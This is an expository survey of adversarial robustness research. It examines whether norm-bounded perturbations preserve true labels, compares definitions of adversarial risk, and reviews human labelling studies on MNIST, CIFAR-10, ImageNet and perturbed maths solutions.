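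Preserving a text's meaning does not always preserve its label. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning, but it can change the correct answer if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, as Morris and colleagues note. The reverse is more common in sentiment tasks. Changing "a funny film" to "a moving film" alters the meaning but leaves the review positive. Some examples with low meaning ratings may therefore have kept their label. A direct test would show people one altered review and ask whether it is positive, negative or impossible to tell. For most reviews, the meaning ratings are a stricter test than this, but they are less relevant to whether the label is preserved.

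### Letting a second model judge the meaning

An attack may try thousands of altered sentences, and people can't rate them all while it runs. Attackers therefore use a second model to measure how similar two texts are. If F is the classifier under attack and S is the similarity model, the attack accepts an altered text x' when

F(x') ≠ F(x) and S(x, x') ≥ ε

where ε is a chosen threshold. This makes the test circular. The attack assumes that F can be fooled and relies on S not to be, although both are models of the same general kind. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, gives a case in which S is at fault. The classifier has to decide whether a statement follows from the sentence "Two bearded men sit side by side". The attack changes the statement from one about two men sitting to one about two women standing. The classifier correctly switches from "follows" to "contradicts",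 but the similarity model rates the two statements as close enough, so the attack records an error by the classifier.

Morris measured how easily two similarity models make this mistake by attacking them. The attack replaced at least three words in a text with their opposites and succeeded if the model still rated the result as similar to the original. A good model should reject these texts but accept many texts from an ordinary synonym attack. Morris combined the success rates of the two attacks, over a range of similarity thresholds, into a score that is 0 for a useless model and higher for a better one.

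The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler also uses, scored between 0.38 and 0.73 across nine combinations of classifier and data set. BERTScore scored between 0.29 and 0.59 and was lower in every combination, though by only 0.001 in one. Yet BERTScore had agreed better with people's ratings of machine translations and done better on a data set of deliberately tricky paraphrases. A similarity model's accuracy on texts collected in advance is therefore a poor guide to its reliability when an attack searches for its mistakes.

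At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the attack with opposites. Morris takes this as a sign that most published examples are real errors by the classifier. The inference is weak because the two attacks search different sets of words, so we can't infer how often bad synonyms get past the judge from how often opposites do. TextFooler's low meaning ratings suggest that bad synonyms often get past the judge.

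The test also counts every text with three words swapped for their opposites as invalid. Such swaps change the meaning, but they don't always change the label. In one of Morris's examples, a review says that a film may please those who love blaring pop songs but that young science fiction fans will leave in disgust. Swapping "please", "love" and "young" for their opposites changes who likes what, but the review is still negative.

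A better similarity model would make fewer mistakes, but the circularity would remain. A system that could reliably decide whether any altered text keeps its class would already be a nearly perfect classifier for the task, and developers could use it in place of the one under attack. Morris and colleagues offer a practical compromise. They set the similarity models' thresholds from human judgements, ran the attack, and then asked people to rate the resulting texts. The last step matters most, because the attack may have found texts on which the models and the people disagree.

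Some recent work on language models also relies on people for this check. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a written solution and which developers use to train other models. They altered solutions to maths problems by adding redundant steps, reordering steps, or inserting confident phrases such as "clearly". These changes are plainly visible but should not affect whether a solution is correct. If the solution is exactly as correct as before, any change in its score is a fault in the reward model.

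Three graduate researchers in mathematics or language processing examined 500 altered solutions without knowing how each had been altered or how the reward models had scored it. They judged whether the final answer was unchanged and whether the reasoning was still coherent, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Their agreement was 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They rejected 1.1% of the solutions with added phrases, 3.6% of those with added steps and 11.3% of those with reordered steps.

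Rules can fail to preserve a label. Shihab and colleagues allowed a reordering only when it respected the dependencies between steps, and about one in nine were still faulty. They removed the faulty solutions that annotators found, but the annotators saw only 500, and the final test set contained 4,687. Unless someone also checked the rest by hand, a similar share of the unexamined reorderings would be faulty. Reordering had the largest effect on Math-Shepherd, one of the five reward models, where it reduced the correlation between score and correctness by 0.152 from 0.381. Some of that drop may come from solutions that the reordering had broken.

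## Perturbations that change or destroy the true class

When an attack rewrites a film review or reorders the steps of a proof, some of the results no longer belong to their original class. The same can happen to an image perturbed within an ordinary norm ball. An evaluator who keeps the clean image's label will count some reasonable answers as errors and miss real errors where the class has changed but the model's answer has not.

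### Three ways to count an error

Suppose each input is a number x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The true class is 1 if x is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. An attacker may move x by up to ε = 0.1. The classifier is perfect, meaning it returns the true class of every number.

An attacker can move 0.45 to 0.52, where the perfect classifier answers 1. If the evaluator keeps the old label, 0, this counts as an error. The attacker can change the true class of any number between 0.4 and 0.6 in this way, so the perfect classifier has a robust error of 0.2. If the evaluator instead uses each moved number's true class, the robust error is 0.

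Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the rival definitions by what they compare the classifier's answer with. Write h for the classifier and c for the function that gives the true class. The modified input x' counts as a success for the attacker in these cases:

- Prediction change: h(x') ≠ h(x), so the classifier's answer has changed.
- Corrupted instance: h(x') ≠ c(x), so the answer differs from the true class of the original. Robust accuracy, as RobustBench reports it, uses this comparison.
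- Error region: h(x') ≠ c(x'), so the answer differs from the true class of the modified input.

The adversarial risk is the probability that a randomly drawn x has at least one such x' within the budget. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) uses the names "constant in the ball" and "exact in the ball". *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) matches the first to corrupted instance and the second to error region.

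The table gives the risks of three classifiers in the one-dimensional example.

| Classifier | Errors on clean inputs | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 1 from 0.5 upward (perfect) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Answers 1 from 0.53 upward | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| Always answers 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The corrupted-instance risk is the same for the first two classifiers. It is 0.2 for any cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6, so it does not distinguish the perfect classifier from one that gets a tenth of clean inputs wrong. With a larger budget of ε = 0.3, the perfect classifier has a higher corrupted-instance risk (0.6) than the classifier that always answers 1 (still 0.5). *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that once the budget covers the whole input space, a constant function minimises the corrupted-instance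 risk, while the true function minimises the error-region risk.

The error-region definition also has drawbacks. A classifier that is rarely wrong can still have a high risk, because an attacker can push every nearby input into the small region where it is wrong. A cut-off of 0.501 gives a clean error of 0.001 but an error-region risk of 0.201. Diochnos and colleagues prove a general result for random strings of n bits. For any classifier that is wrong on 1% of them, an attacker who may change about 1.17√n bits can raise the error to 50%. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is 117 bits.

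The definition is also hard to apply, because the evaluator needs the true class of every input that the attacker might reach, and for photographs that means asking people. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that the corrupted-instance risk, by contrast, requires only the labels already in the data set.

The two risks agree whenever every perturbation within the budget is label-preserving, meaning c(x') = c(x) for every x' in the ball. Diochnos and colleagues call this condition truth proximity. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* uses the error-region version because much of the data in the problems it studies lies near the boundary between classes.

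When the condition fails, the usual score can also make a bad classifier look robust. Suppose the inputs are random bits and the true class is 1 when two particular bits are both 1. A classifier has wrongly learned to require those two bits and 98 others, so it answers 0 to almost everything. An attacker must change about 50 bits on average to alter its answer, according to a formula in Diochnos and colleagues' paper. But the attacker can change the true class to 1 by setting the two bits that determine it, which takes one change on average, and the classifier still wrongly answers 0.

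### Digits that turn into other digits

Tramèr and colleagues gave names to these two kinds of failure. Both start from an input x that the classifier f labels correctly. A sensitivity example is an input x* within distance ε of x for which f(x*) ≠ f(x). Calling it an error assumes that the true class has stayed the same. An invariance example meets three conditions:

1. f(x*) = f(x)
2. O(x*) ≠ O(x), and O(x*) ≠ ⊥
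3. ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

The second condition requires the perturbed image to belong to a new class, so an unreadable blot doesn't count. Without the third condition, the attack would be trivial, because any ordinary 3 that the classifier labels as an 8 would be an invariance example for every image of an 8.

To find invariance examples, Tramèr and colleagues searched for the smallest change that turns one MNIST digit into another. For the L0 norm, the search starts from a test image, say an 8, and goes through these steps:

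1. Take the training images of all other digits and make rotated, shifted, sheared and resized copies of them. A slightly tilted 3 is still a 3.
2. Choose the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels.
3. Mark the pixels that differ by more than half of the full range and group them into clusters.
4. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. With three clusters, this gives eight candidates.
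5. Use an image generator trained on digits to estimate how plausible each candidate is as an example of the new class, and keep the best.

The last three steps halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful examples changed about 26 of 784 pixels. For the L∞ norm, the search picks a promising target, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and moves every pixel towards it by at most ε. Neither search uses the classifier, so the researchers could test many models on the same images. One researcher also altered 50 randomly chosen digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

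Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. The table shows how often the class changed, which required at least 70% of the labellers to agree on a new label. For images whose class changed, it also shows how often an ordinary network and one trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3 gave the new label.

| Perturbation | Class changed | Ordinary network gave new label | Robust network gave new label |
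|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% | not reported | not reported |
| L∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% | not reported | not reported |

The robust network did worse than the ordinary one on every set. The comparison rests on few images, since the 21% and 37% are shares of only 100 digits. Each altered digit received only about five judgements, so 70% agreement meant roughly four people out of five. For the L0 attack, the paper reports 55 changed digits, 34 unchanged and 18 without a consensus. These add up to 107 rather than 100, so one of the counts must be wrong.

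The gap at ε = 0.4 between 37% for the automatic search and 88% for the handmade perturbations suggests that the search missed many possible class changes. The share of digits with a class-changing perturbation in the ball is therefore probably much closer to 88%.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network that, for at least 87% of test digits, provably returns the original label for every input within an L∞ distance of 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that budget, it returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade examples, it agreed with people on 12%.

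If 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones changed class, a model that always returned the original label would agree with people on the remaining 63% and 12%, the same scores the network got. The low scores are thus a direct result of the guarantee. The network's error at this budget is at most 13% under the corrupted-instance definition, but about 88% on the handmade examples under the error-region definition, which counts one wrong answer anywhere in the ball as an error.

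With a budget of 0.4, no classifier can follow the old-label rule for every digit. The close pair of different digits in Goodfellow's lecture were 0.76 apart under L∞, so balls of radius 0.4 around them overlap, and a classifier can return only one label in the overlap. A smaller budget doesn't remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues report that even networks trained for budgets below 0.1 handled invariance examples worse than an undefended network.

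### Why one norm ball cannot prevent both errors

Tramèr and colleagues trace the conflict to the distance measure. They call a measure aligned with the oracle if every image of x's own class is closer to x than any image of another class. The L2 norm fails this test on MNIST, where random noise can move a 4 further than the distance to the nearest 9. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that gives x a different class:

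ε*(x) = min{‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥}}

If the measure is misaligned at x, some image with the same class y as x lies further from x than ε*(x). Training for robustness within a ball around x of radius at most ε*(x) does not protect the model at that image, so a sensitivity example may exist there. A larger ball contains the nearest image of another class, so training on it trains the model to label that image y, which creates an invariance example.

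The larger ball is the worse option, because a classifier must make errors to be robust across all of it, whereas one that is robust across the smaller ball may still make errors but doesn't have to. A perfect classifier would make neither kind of error, so the trade-off applies only to training and scoring with a norm ball.

An aligned measure would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, we could take one labelled image of each class and give any new image the label of the closest one. By the definition of alignment, the closest one must be from the right class, so this procedure never errs. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define the distance between two images as 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 otherwise, and this measure is aligned.

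The proof uses a very strict definition, under which every 3, however badly written, is closer to every other 3 than to any 5. A measure that matched the oracle only near each clean image would be useful for testing robustness and might be easier to build, which the lemma does not rule out.

Tramèr and colleagues use a toy problem to show how a network can ignore a change of class and still score well on clean test images. The first feature is −0.5 or 0.5, and its sign determines the true class. The second is −1 or 1 and has little to do with the class in general, but in the cleaned-up data set it almost always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the second feature is accurate on this data and withstands changes of up to 0.99. An attacker can change the true class by moving the first feature by slightly more than 0.5, and the classifier's output will not change. In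 MNIST, the number of bright pixels may play a similar role, because it predicts an 8 fairly well and still does so after changes of 0.4 per pixel.

Gourdeau and colleagues prove a related result for the error-region definition. If two bits always agree in the data, a learner cannot determine from any number of examples which one sets the class. An attacker who flips one bit can exploit a wrong guess, so any learning method has a risk of at least one half in one of the two cases. More knowledge about the task can help. When Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks on slightly rotated and shifted digits, the networks agreed with people more often, though those trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

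### Colour images at 16/255

Photographs of different classes are farther apart, but a large enough perturbation can still change the class a person sees. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which patterned noise of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. They cite another study in which noise of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images.

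In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) divide the ball around a clean image into two sets, defined without reference to any model's answer. Images in the oracle-invariant set keep the original label, and images in the oracle-sensitive set lose it. They want a classifier to keep its answer on the first set and follow the oracle on the second, and they set no requirement for images that nobody can label.

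In ordinary adversarial training, the developer ignores this division, attacking each training image and training the network to return the original label for the result. On CIFAR-10, raising the training perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255 cut the clean accuracy of a network trained with projected gradient descent from 81.1% to 64.9%. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the drop to contradictory labels. An image of a frog perturbed by 16/255 may look partly like a deer, but its training label is still "frog".

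Their own method uses ordinary adversarial training up to three-quarters of the maximum budget, which is 12/255 here. From there on, it alternates between two kinds of example:

- For oracle-sensitive examples, it attacks the network in the usual way but softens the target. The network learns to match α·f(x) + (1 − α)·f(x + δ̂), where f(x) is its output on the clean image and f(x + δ̂) is its output under a perturbation at least as large as the maximum budget. The weight α sets how far the target moves towards the new class.
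- For oracle-invariant examples, the attack raises the loss while keeping down the LPIPS distance, a measure computed by a neural network that tracks how different two images look to people.

Labelling perturbed images during training would cost too much, so the method uses the network's own prediction in place of the oracle's. It outperformed existing defences at perturbation bounds of 8/255 and 16/255. But a test based on attacks designed to preserve labels cannot show whether the network agrees with people when the true class changes.

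Reznik and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a robust network can stand in for people. They generated images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed. These images test where the classifiers place the boundary between classes, although they are not norm-bounded perturbations. Each of the four classifiers used to make the images agreed with people about half the time on its own images. That average is almost inevitable, because when two classifiers give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one of them agrees with the participant. The results from 17 other robust models, not used to make the images, are more informative. These models matched individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants matched one another 81% of the time.

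### Images that fooled the best CIFAR-10 model

Whether a perturbation of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 preserves the true class depends partly on which network the attacker targets. Faint, meaningless noise can change an ordinary network's prediction. Changing the prediction of a network trained to resist such noise takes stronger evidence, so the attack tends to add features of another class. Addepalli and colleagues treat all perturbations up to this size as invisible and therefore label-preserving, although there are also doubts about whether they are invisible.

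According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found that perturbations with a small L2 norm can change the category people report for ImageNet photographs, and that this works better when the attacked network is robust. Extra viewing time may not help people recover the original category. Elsayed and colleagues, by contrast, used ordinary networks and found large effects mainly when people had little time to look.

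Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more computing power could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million synthetic images and fitted formulas to the results. They predicted from these formulas that robust accuracy at 8/255 levels off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips at the time. Their best network reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

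To see whether the predicted ceiling was real, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that this network got wrong. For each image they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They also labelled the clean version of each. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can read images, served as a fourth rater for the attacked images.

People did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the clean versions. If they had classified all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. By the same calculation, GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

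The researchers then classed an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these (about 280), most raters made the same wrong choice as the network, so the image seemed to show another class. The others were too ambiguous to recognise. Excluding the 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273) and the human estimate to 96.46%.

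The 90.46% is a rough upper estimate of how accurately people classify these images. People saw only the images the network got wrong, and the estimate assumes they would classify the rest perfectly. If they misjudged just 2% of the rest, their average would fall to 89%. The attack also targeted the network, and one aimed at people might have fooled them more often. The formulas and the raters both gave about 90%, which is suggestive, but the formulas' figure is a long extrapolation and the raters' figure comes from only three people.

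The count of 727 could be too high or too low. The raters were team members who knew what the study was about, which may have made them quicker to find an image unclear or more practised at reading noisy ones. The rule for validity was lenient. If an image were so ambiguous that all four raters guessed between two classes, at least two would pick the original label 69% of the time, and the image would pass. But some images were hard to begin with. The network misclassifies about 630 of the 10,000 clean test images, and these are among its 2,629 failures. To know how many images the attack spoiled, we would need to apply the same rule to the clean versions.

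The corrected score of 79.49% also overstates the network's robustness. All the removed images are ones the network got wrong, so removing them could only raise its score. Another network would have failed on a different set. AutoAttack stops once it finds one successful perturbation. If that perturbation changes or destroys the true class, the ball may still contain another that preserves the class and fools the network. A proper correction would require a new search limited to label-preserving perturbations.

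The best reported robust accuracy at this budget has risen only slightly since then. The 75.28% in Bunzel's survey is for a network called MeanSparse, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on the leaderboard. A stronger attack may explain the difference. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second because a later attack cut its score from 44.78% to 42.25%. If its CIFAR-10 score also fell, 73.71% may still be the highest score that later attacks have not reduced.

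Later evidence that the class changes at 8/255 is informal. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture at EPFL where the audience saw two attacked CIFAR-100 images and a short list of classes. Most people called a perturbed house a road and a perturbed sea a mountain, as the network had. A test with two images and a short list of answers can't show how common such changes are.

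### Noise that a network still labels correctly

An attack can also destroy the class without replacing it. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual rules by requiring that the perturbation exceed a minimum size and that the network keep its original answer. The attack repeatedly adjusts the image to make the network more certain of the original class. Whenever the image comes too close to the original, the attack moves it back out to the minimum distance.

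On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 gave every attacked image the same label as the original, with almost 100% confidence. Five people labelled clean and attacked images, one at a time, and could answer "cannot tell". The table shows their answers at several L2 distances from the original.

| L2 distance | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People gave the original class | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
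| People answered "cannot tell" | 7% | 0% | 11% | 37% | 78% | 83% |

An L2 distance of 16 is 32 times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and comes to about 74 steps out of 255 per colour value, so the pictures unsurprisingly became unrecognisable. Random noise of the same size made them about as hard to recognise. The pilot collected only 260 judgements, 12 of them at the largest distance, which is too few to show whether the attack's noise affects people differently from random noise. But the drop in recognition between distances of 5 and 12 is much too large to be due to chance.

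These images are not invariance examples in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, because the oracle labels them ⊥ rather than another class. It is debatable whether the network makes a mistake, since it must choose one of ten labels and picks the image's original class. Its confidence is harder to justify. Borji tried two detectors that rely on the network's confidence, and neither flagged any of the images. A third detector, which checks whether the network's internal activity resembles its activity on clean images, flagged all of them. When the attack was also designed to keep that activity normal, the third detector flagged none.

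Adversarial training did not help. A network with 45% robust accuracy against small perturbations kept its original answer on every one of these images. Its training rewarded keeping the same answer under small noise, but not becoming less certain when noise has destroyed the image.

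## How robustness papers treat the two conditions as one

Robust accuracy compares a model's answer on a perturbed image with the label of the clean one. Researchers usually justify this by pointing out how small the perturbation is. Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules, stated or implied, in well over fifty papers on defences: the attacker receives a randomly drawn image, may add any perturbation with a norm of at most ε, and wins if the model errs. The usual reasoning behind these rules runs as follows:

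1. The perturbation is within ε.
2. So nobody can see it.
3. So the true class is unchanged.
4. So any change in the model's answer is an error.
5. So the model is insecure.

Claim 2 is that the perturbation is imperceptible, and claim 3 is that it preserves the label. Anyone who accepts the whole chain of claims has no reason to test either one.

### Where the reasoning breaks

Perturbations with a small norm can be visible at budgets that many papers use. People shown single images with noise of 8/255 do better than chance at spotting it, and comparison with the original is a stricter test of invisibility. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) reports such a comparison on Mechanical Turk. Workers saw two ImageNet photographs for one second each, separated by a quarter-second blank screen, and said whether they were the same. They answered "different" for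 4.1% of identical pairs. When one photograph carried L∞ noise, that figure was 7% at 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255.

The step from an invisible change to an unchanged class is the strongest in the chain. It fails for images near the border between classes, but it holds when people judge the class by eye and agree on the clean image by a clear margin. Even Gilmer and colleagues, who reject much of the usual reasoning, call indistinguishable changes "axiomatically content-preserving". But claim 3 depends on claim 2, so once people can see a perturbation, somebody has to check whether the class has changed. Goodfellow's grey noise on MNIST digits left them readable, but raters rejected 727 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images after an attack at 8/255.

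Claim 4 follows from claim 3 only if the model classified the clean image correctly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that some papers count an input as adversarial whenever the model classifies it differently from the original. Under that rule, a perturbation that corrects a model's mistake counts as a successful attack. The inference also assumes that each image has only one correct label, but a photograph of a dog with a ball could be correctly labeled "dog" or "ball".

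Claim 5 depends on assumptions about how people use the model. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) points out that developers usually deploy models as parts of larger systems, so a model error does not necessarily make the system fail. An attacker must also be able to make the change and gain something from it.

Papers often reverse the last step and treat high robust accuracy as evidence of security. This inference is weaker, because an attacker doesn't have to stay inside the ball, or even perturb anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments on 100 ImageNet classes, an ordinary network misclassified 10.9% of clean images and one trained to resist L∞ noise misclassified 18.3%. The test set attack would therefore take about nine tries on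 average against the ordinary network and between five and six against the robust one.

### How papers merge the conditions

Some papers treat a norm bound as enough to meet both conditions. Addepalli and colleagues write that perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 are imperceptible, "ensuring that the Oracle label is unchanged". *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, explains that attackers keep perturbations within ε "to ensure they remain visually imperceptible", which lets them fool a network "without raising suspicion". Its formula for an attack has a single constraint, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, which can stand for a limit on each pixel, low visibility, or "maintaining the semantic content of the image". These three constraints allow different sets of images. For example, a bright line across a handwritten digit may preserve the content, but it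 is obvious and changes some pixels completely.

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* merges the two conditions in its notation by expressing imperceptibility as h(x) = h(x_adv), where h gives the class and location that a person perceives. If h is the oracle, this equation defines label preservation. A visible scratch in the corner of a scan could satisfy it.

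The CT study is also an example of the habit of claiming invisibility without testing it. The researchers write that their attacks caused up to 75% misclassification "while remaining visually imperceptible", but they report no test in which people looked at the attacked scans. They count perturbations of up to 0.05 as imperceptible in their results section, and up to 0.1 in their discussion. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these limits are about 13/255 and 26/255.

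Skipping the test matters more here than it would for photographs of animals, because the classes are grades of visibility. Human observers looked for a faint disc in each clean scan and graded their confidence that it was there from 0 (not present) to 3 (certainly present), and the network learned to predict the grade. Noise that made the disc harder to see could change the correct grade from 3 to 2, and a network that changed its answer to match would be correct. The researchers could have checked for this by asking observers to grade the attacked scans too.

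In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) begin by writing that small changes can flip a prediction "even though the change is invisible", and they call the L∞ ball an imperceptibility constraint. Yet in their first figure, which compares attacks at 16/255, they point out "visible saturation artifacts" in two of them. They explain that many attacks push a large share of the colour values to the limit, which produces coloured speckles. Later they state that the L∞ constraint alone "does not ensure imperceptibility". The opening seems to repeat a convention that the researchers no longer believe.

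A paper's test can also fail to match its claim. Guo, Qian and colleagues want attacks to avoid suspicion, but the measures they recommend include PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, which all compare an image with its original. Someone who sees the image online has no original to compare it with, and may accept a large change such as the colour filter in *Hide and Seek*.

SCOOTER, by Fazlija and colleagues, has the opposite mismatch, since it uses ratings of single images to judge imperceptibility. An attack that passed this test would be inconspicuous, but its changes might still be obvious next to the original. The mismatch did not affect the results, because all six attacks failed, and a change that people notice without seeing the original is not imperceptible. A side-by-side test can support a claim about single images only if people see no difference and the original looks normal.

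Finally, some papers report robust accuracy at budgets known to change the class of some images. Addepalli and colleagues acknowledge that perturbations of 16/255 can change the class of a CIFAR-10 image, and that attacks using a robust network's gradients tend to produce such changes. They therefore prefer to measure robustness at this budget with attacks that use no gradients, such as Square, which searches at random. But they also list scores under GAMA, a gradient-based attack. A network trained in the ordinary way at 8/255 scored 26.5% at 16/255 under Square and 15.8% under GAMA. GAMA may be the stronger attack, or it may have changed the class of some images, in which case the network was right to change its answer. People would have to label the perturbed images to tell which explanation is correct.

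Very high scores on MNIST raise the same doubt. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports invariance examples inside the ball for classifiers trained to be robust. It suggests that some defences with such scores have fitted peculiarities of MNIST and may not agree with people any more often.

### Papers that keep the conditions apart

Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish two threat models. Their perceptual threat model allows every imperceptible perturbation of a natural image. The attacker may replace a natural image x with any x' for which d*(x, x') ≤ ε*, where d* measures how different two images look to a person and the threshold ε* may vary from image to image. The unrestricted threat model, which they take from Brown and colleagues, allows any image that people and the classifier label differently. Only the unrestricted model allows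 a conspicuous patch that leaves the object recognisable.

Nobody can compute d*, so Laidlaw and colleagues replace it with LPIPS, the L2 distance between a neural network's rescaled internal activations on the two images. Across several attacks at three strengths each, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of image pairs that people called different.

That makes LPIPS a good guide to visibility, but Laidlaw and colleagues overstate what their attacks achieve. They write that their strongest attack cut the most robust network to 2.4% accuracy "while remaining imperceptible", but at the strength they used, people called 27% of the attacked pairs different, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs.

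LPIPS is a poorer guide to whether a perturbation changes the class. Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS computed with AlexNet, the version Laidlaw and colleagues had used, failed to separate perturbations that preserve the class from those that change it. LPIPS computed with an adversarially trained network separated them well. This is evidence that a measure can track what people notice without tracking which class they would assign to the image.

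Assion and colleagues separate several meanings of "imperceptible". A change may have a small norm, or it may be unremarkable by some other measure, as a slight rotation is. The model's wrong output may look plausible to someone checking it, or the attack may evade detection software. They argue that researchers should treat the measure as a replaceable part of an attack, because real attackers don't have to use a norm. Their scheme describes an attacker's goal by the wrong output wanted, the kind of imperceptibility, and the range of inputs on which the attack should work. It doesn't include label preservation, so anyone who builds an attack from these parts has to check separately that the true class hasn't changed.

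Borji makes the separation most directly, by writing down two definitions. With g for the oracle and f for the model, and assuming that f classifies x correctly, they are:

- Norm-bounded: D(x, x') < ε and f(x') ≠ g(x).
- Class-preserving: g(x') = g(x) and f(x') ≠ g(x).

The second definition has no distance in it. Borji sees "no point in assuming imperceptibility", because many systems have nobody watching their inputs.

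Adding a budget to the class-preserving definition gives a better score than robust accuracy. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the true class changes at 0.5 and the attacker may move a number by up to 0.1. Robust error was 0.2 for both the perfect classifier and one that switches at 0.53. If only class-preserving moves count, the perfect classifier's error is 0, while the other's is 0.13 because it fails on numbers from 0.5 up to 0.63.

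Borji also writes, mistakenly, that the class-preserving definition includes everything in the norm-bounded one. Moving an input from 0.45 to 0.52 changes its true class, so a perfect classifier changes its prediction too. That change counts as an error under the norm-bounded definition but not under the class-preserving one. Borji's claim holds only if every perturbation in the ball preserves the class, an assumption the class-preserving definition doesn't need.

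### The norm ball as a toy problem

The best defence of the norm ball does not rely on claim 2. Goodfellow presents it as a toy game for basic research, and compares it to the fruit flies that geneticists study. To test a classifier on inputs outside a data set, an evaluator needs to know their true classes, and paying people to label every attacked image is slow and expensive. The evaluator can instead copy the label of a nearby image that people have already labelled, and the ball sets how close the two images must be for this to be safe.

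On this view, ε should be as large as possible while preserving the class, so that the test covers more inputs. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that researchers want perturbations small so that nobody sees them. He writes that the game "shouldn't be primarily about human perception". L∞ works better here than L2 because it limits how much each pixel can change, so an attacker can't concentrate the budget on a few strokes and redraw a digit.

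Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness within a norm ball doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they think that failure within the ball "almost certainly" implies failure against realistic attacks. An exact threat model also makes claims about a defence falsifiable, unlike a vaguer description of an attacker. *Position* (2025) gives a reason to value this exactness: researchers studying attacks on large language models now face problems that are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate, although even the toy norm-ball problem remains largely unsolved.

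Gilmer and colleagues reply that the toy problem has not met the hopes of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who devised it and expected it to be easy to evaluate and its solutions to carry over to other problems. Copying labels is easy, but finding the worst perturbation is hard, and later attacks showed that 18 published defences were less robust than reported. The most successful defences optimise the score directly, and Gilmer and colleagues write that these solutions seem not to generalise to other threat models. Goodfellow, who also co-authored Gilmer and colleagues' paper, adds a note that research on small perturbations may still be useful basic research with later benefits for security.

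Laidlaw and colleagues published experiments two years later that test how far such solutions carry over. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes to resist L∞ noise, L2 noise, or any change within a given LPIPS distance, then attacked each network in seven ways. The table shows how often people noticed each attack in the pair test and how many images each network classified correctly.

| Attack | Pairs called different | Trained on L∞ | Trained on L2 | Trained on LPIPS |
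|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| L∞ noise, 4/255 | 11% | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| L2 noise | 12% | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| Altered JPEG data | 16% | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Small shifts of pixels | 17% | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Altered colours | 42% | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| All five above | not tested | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |
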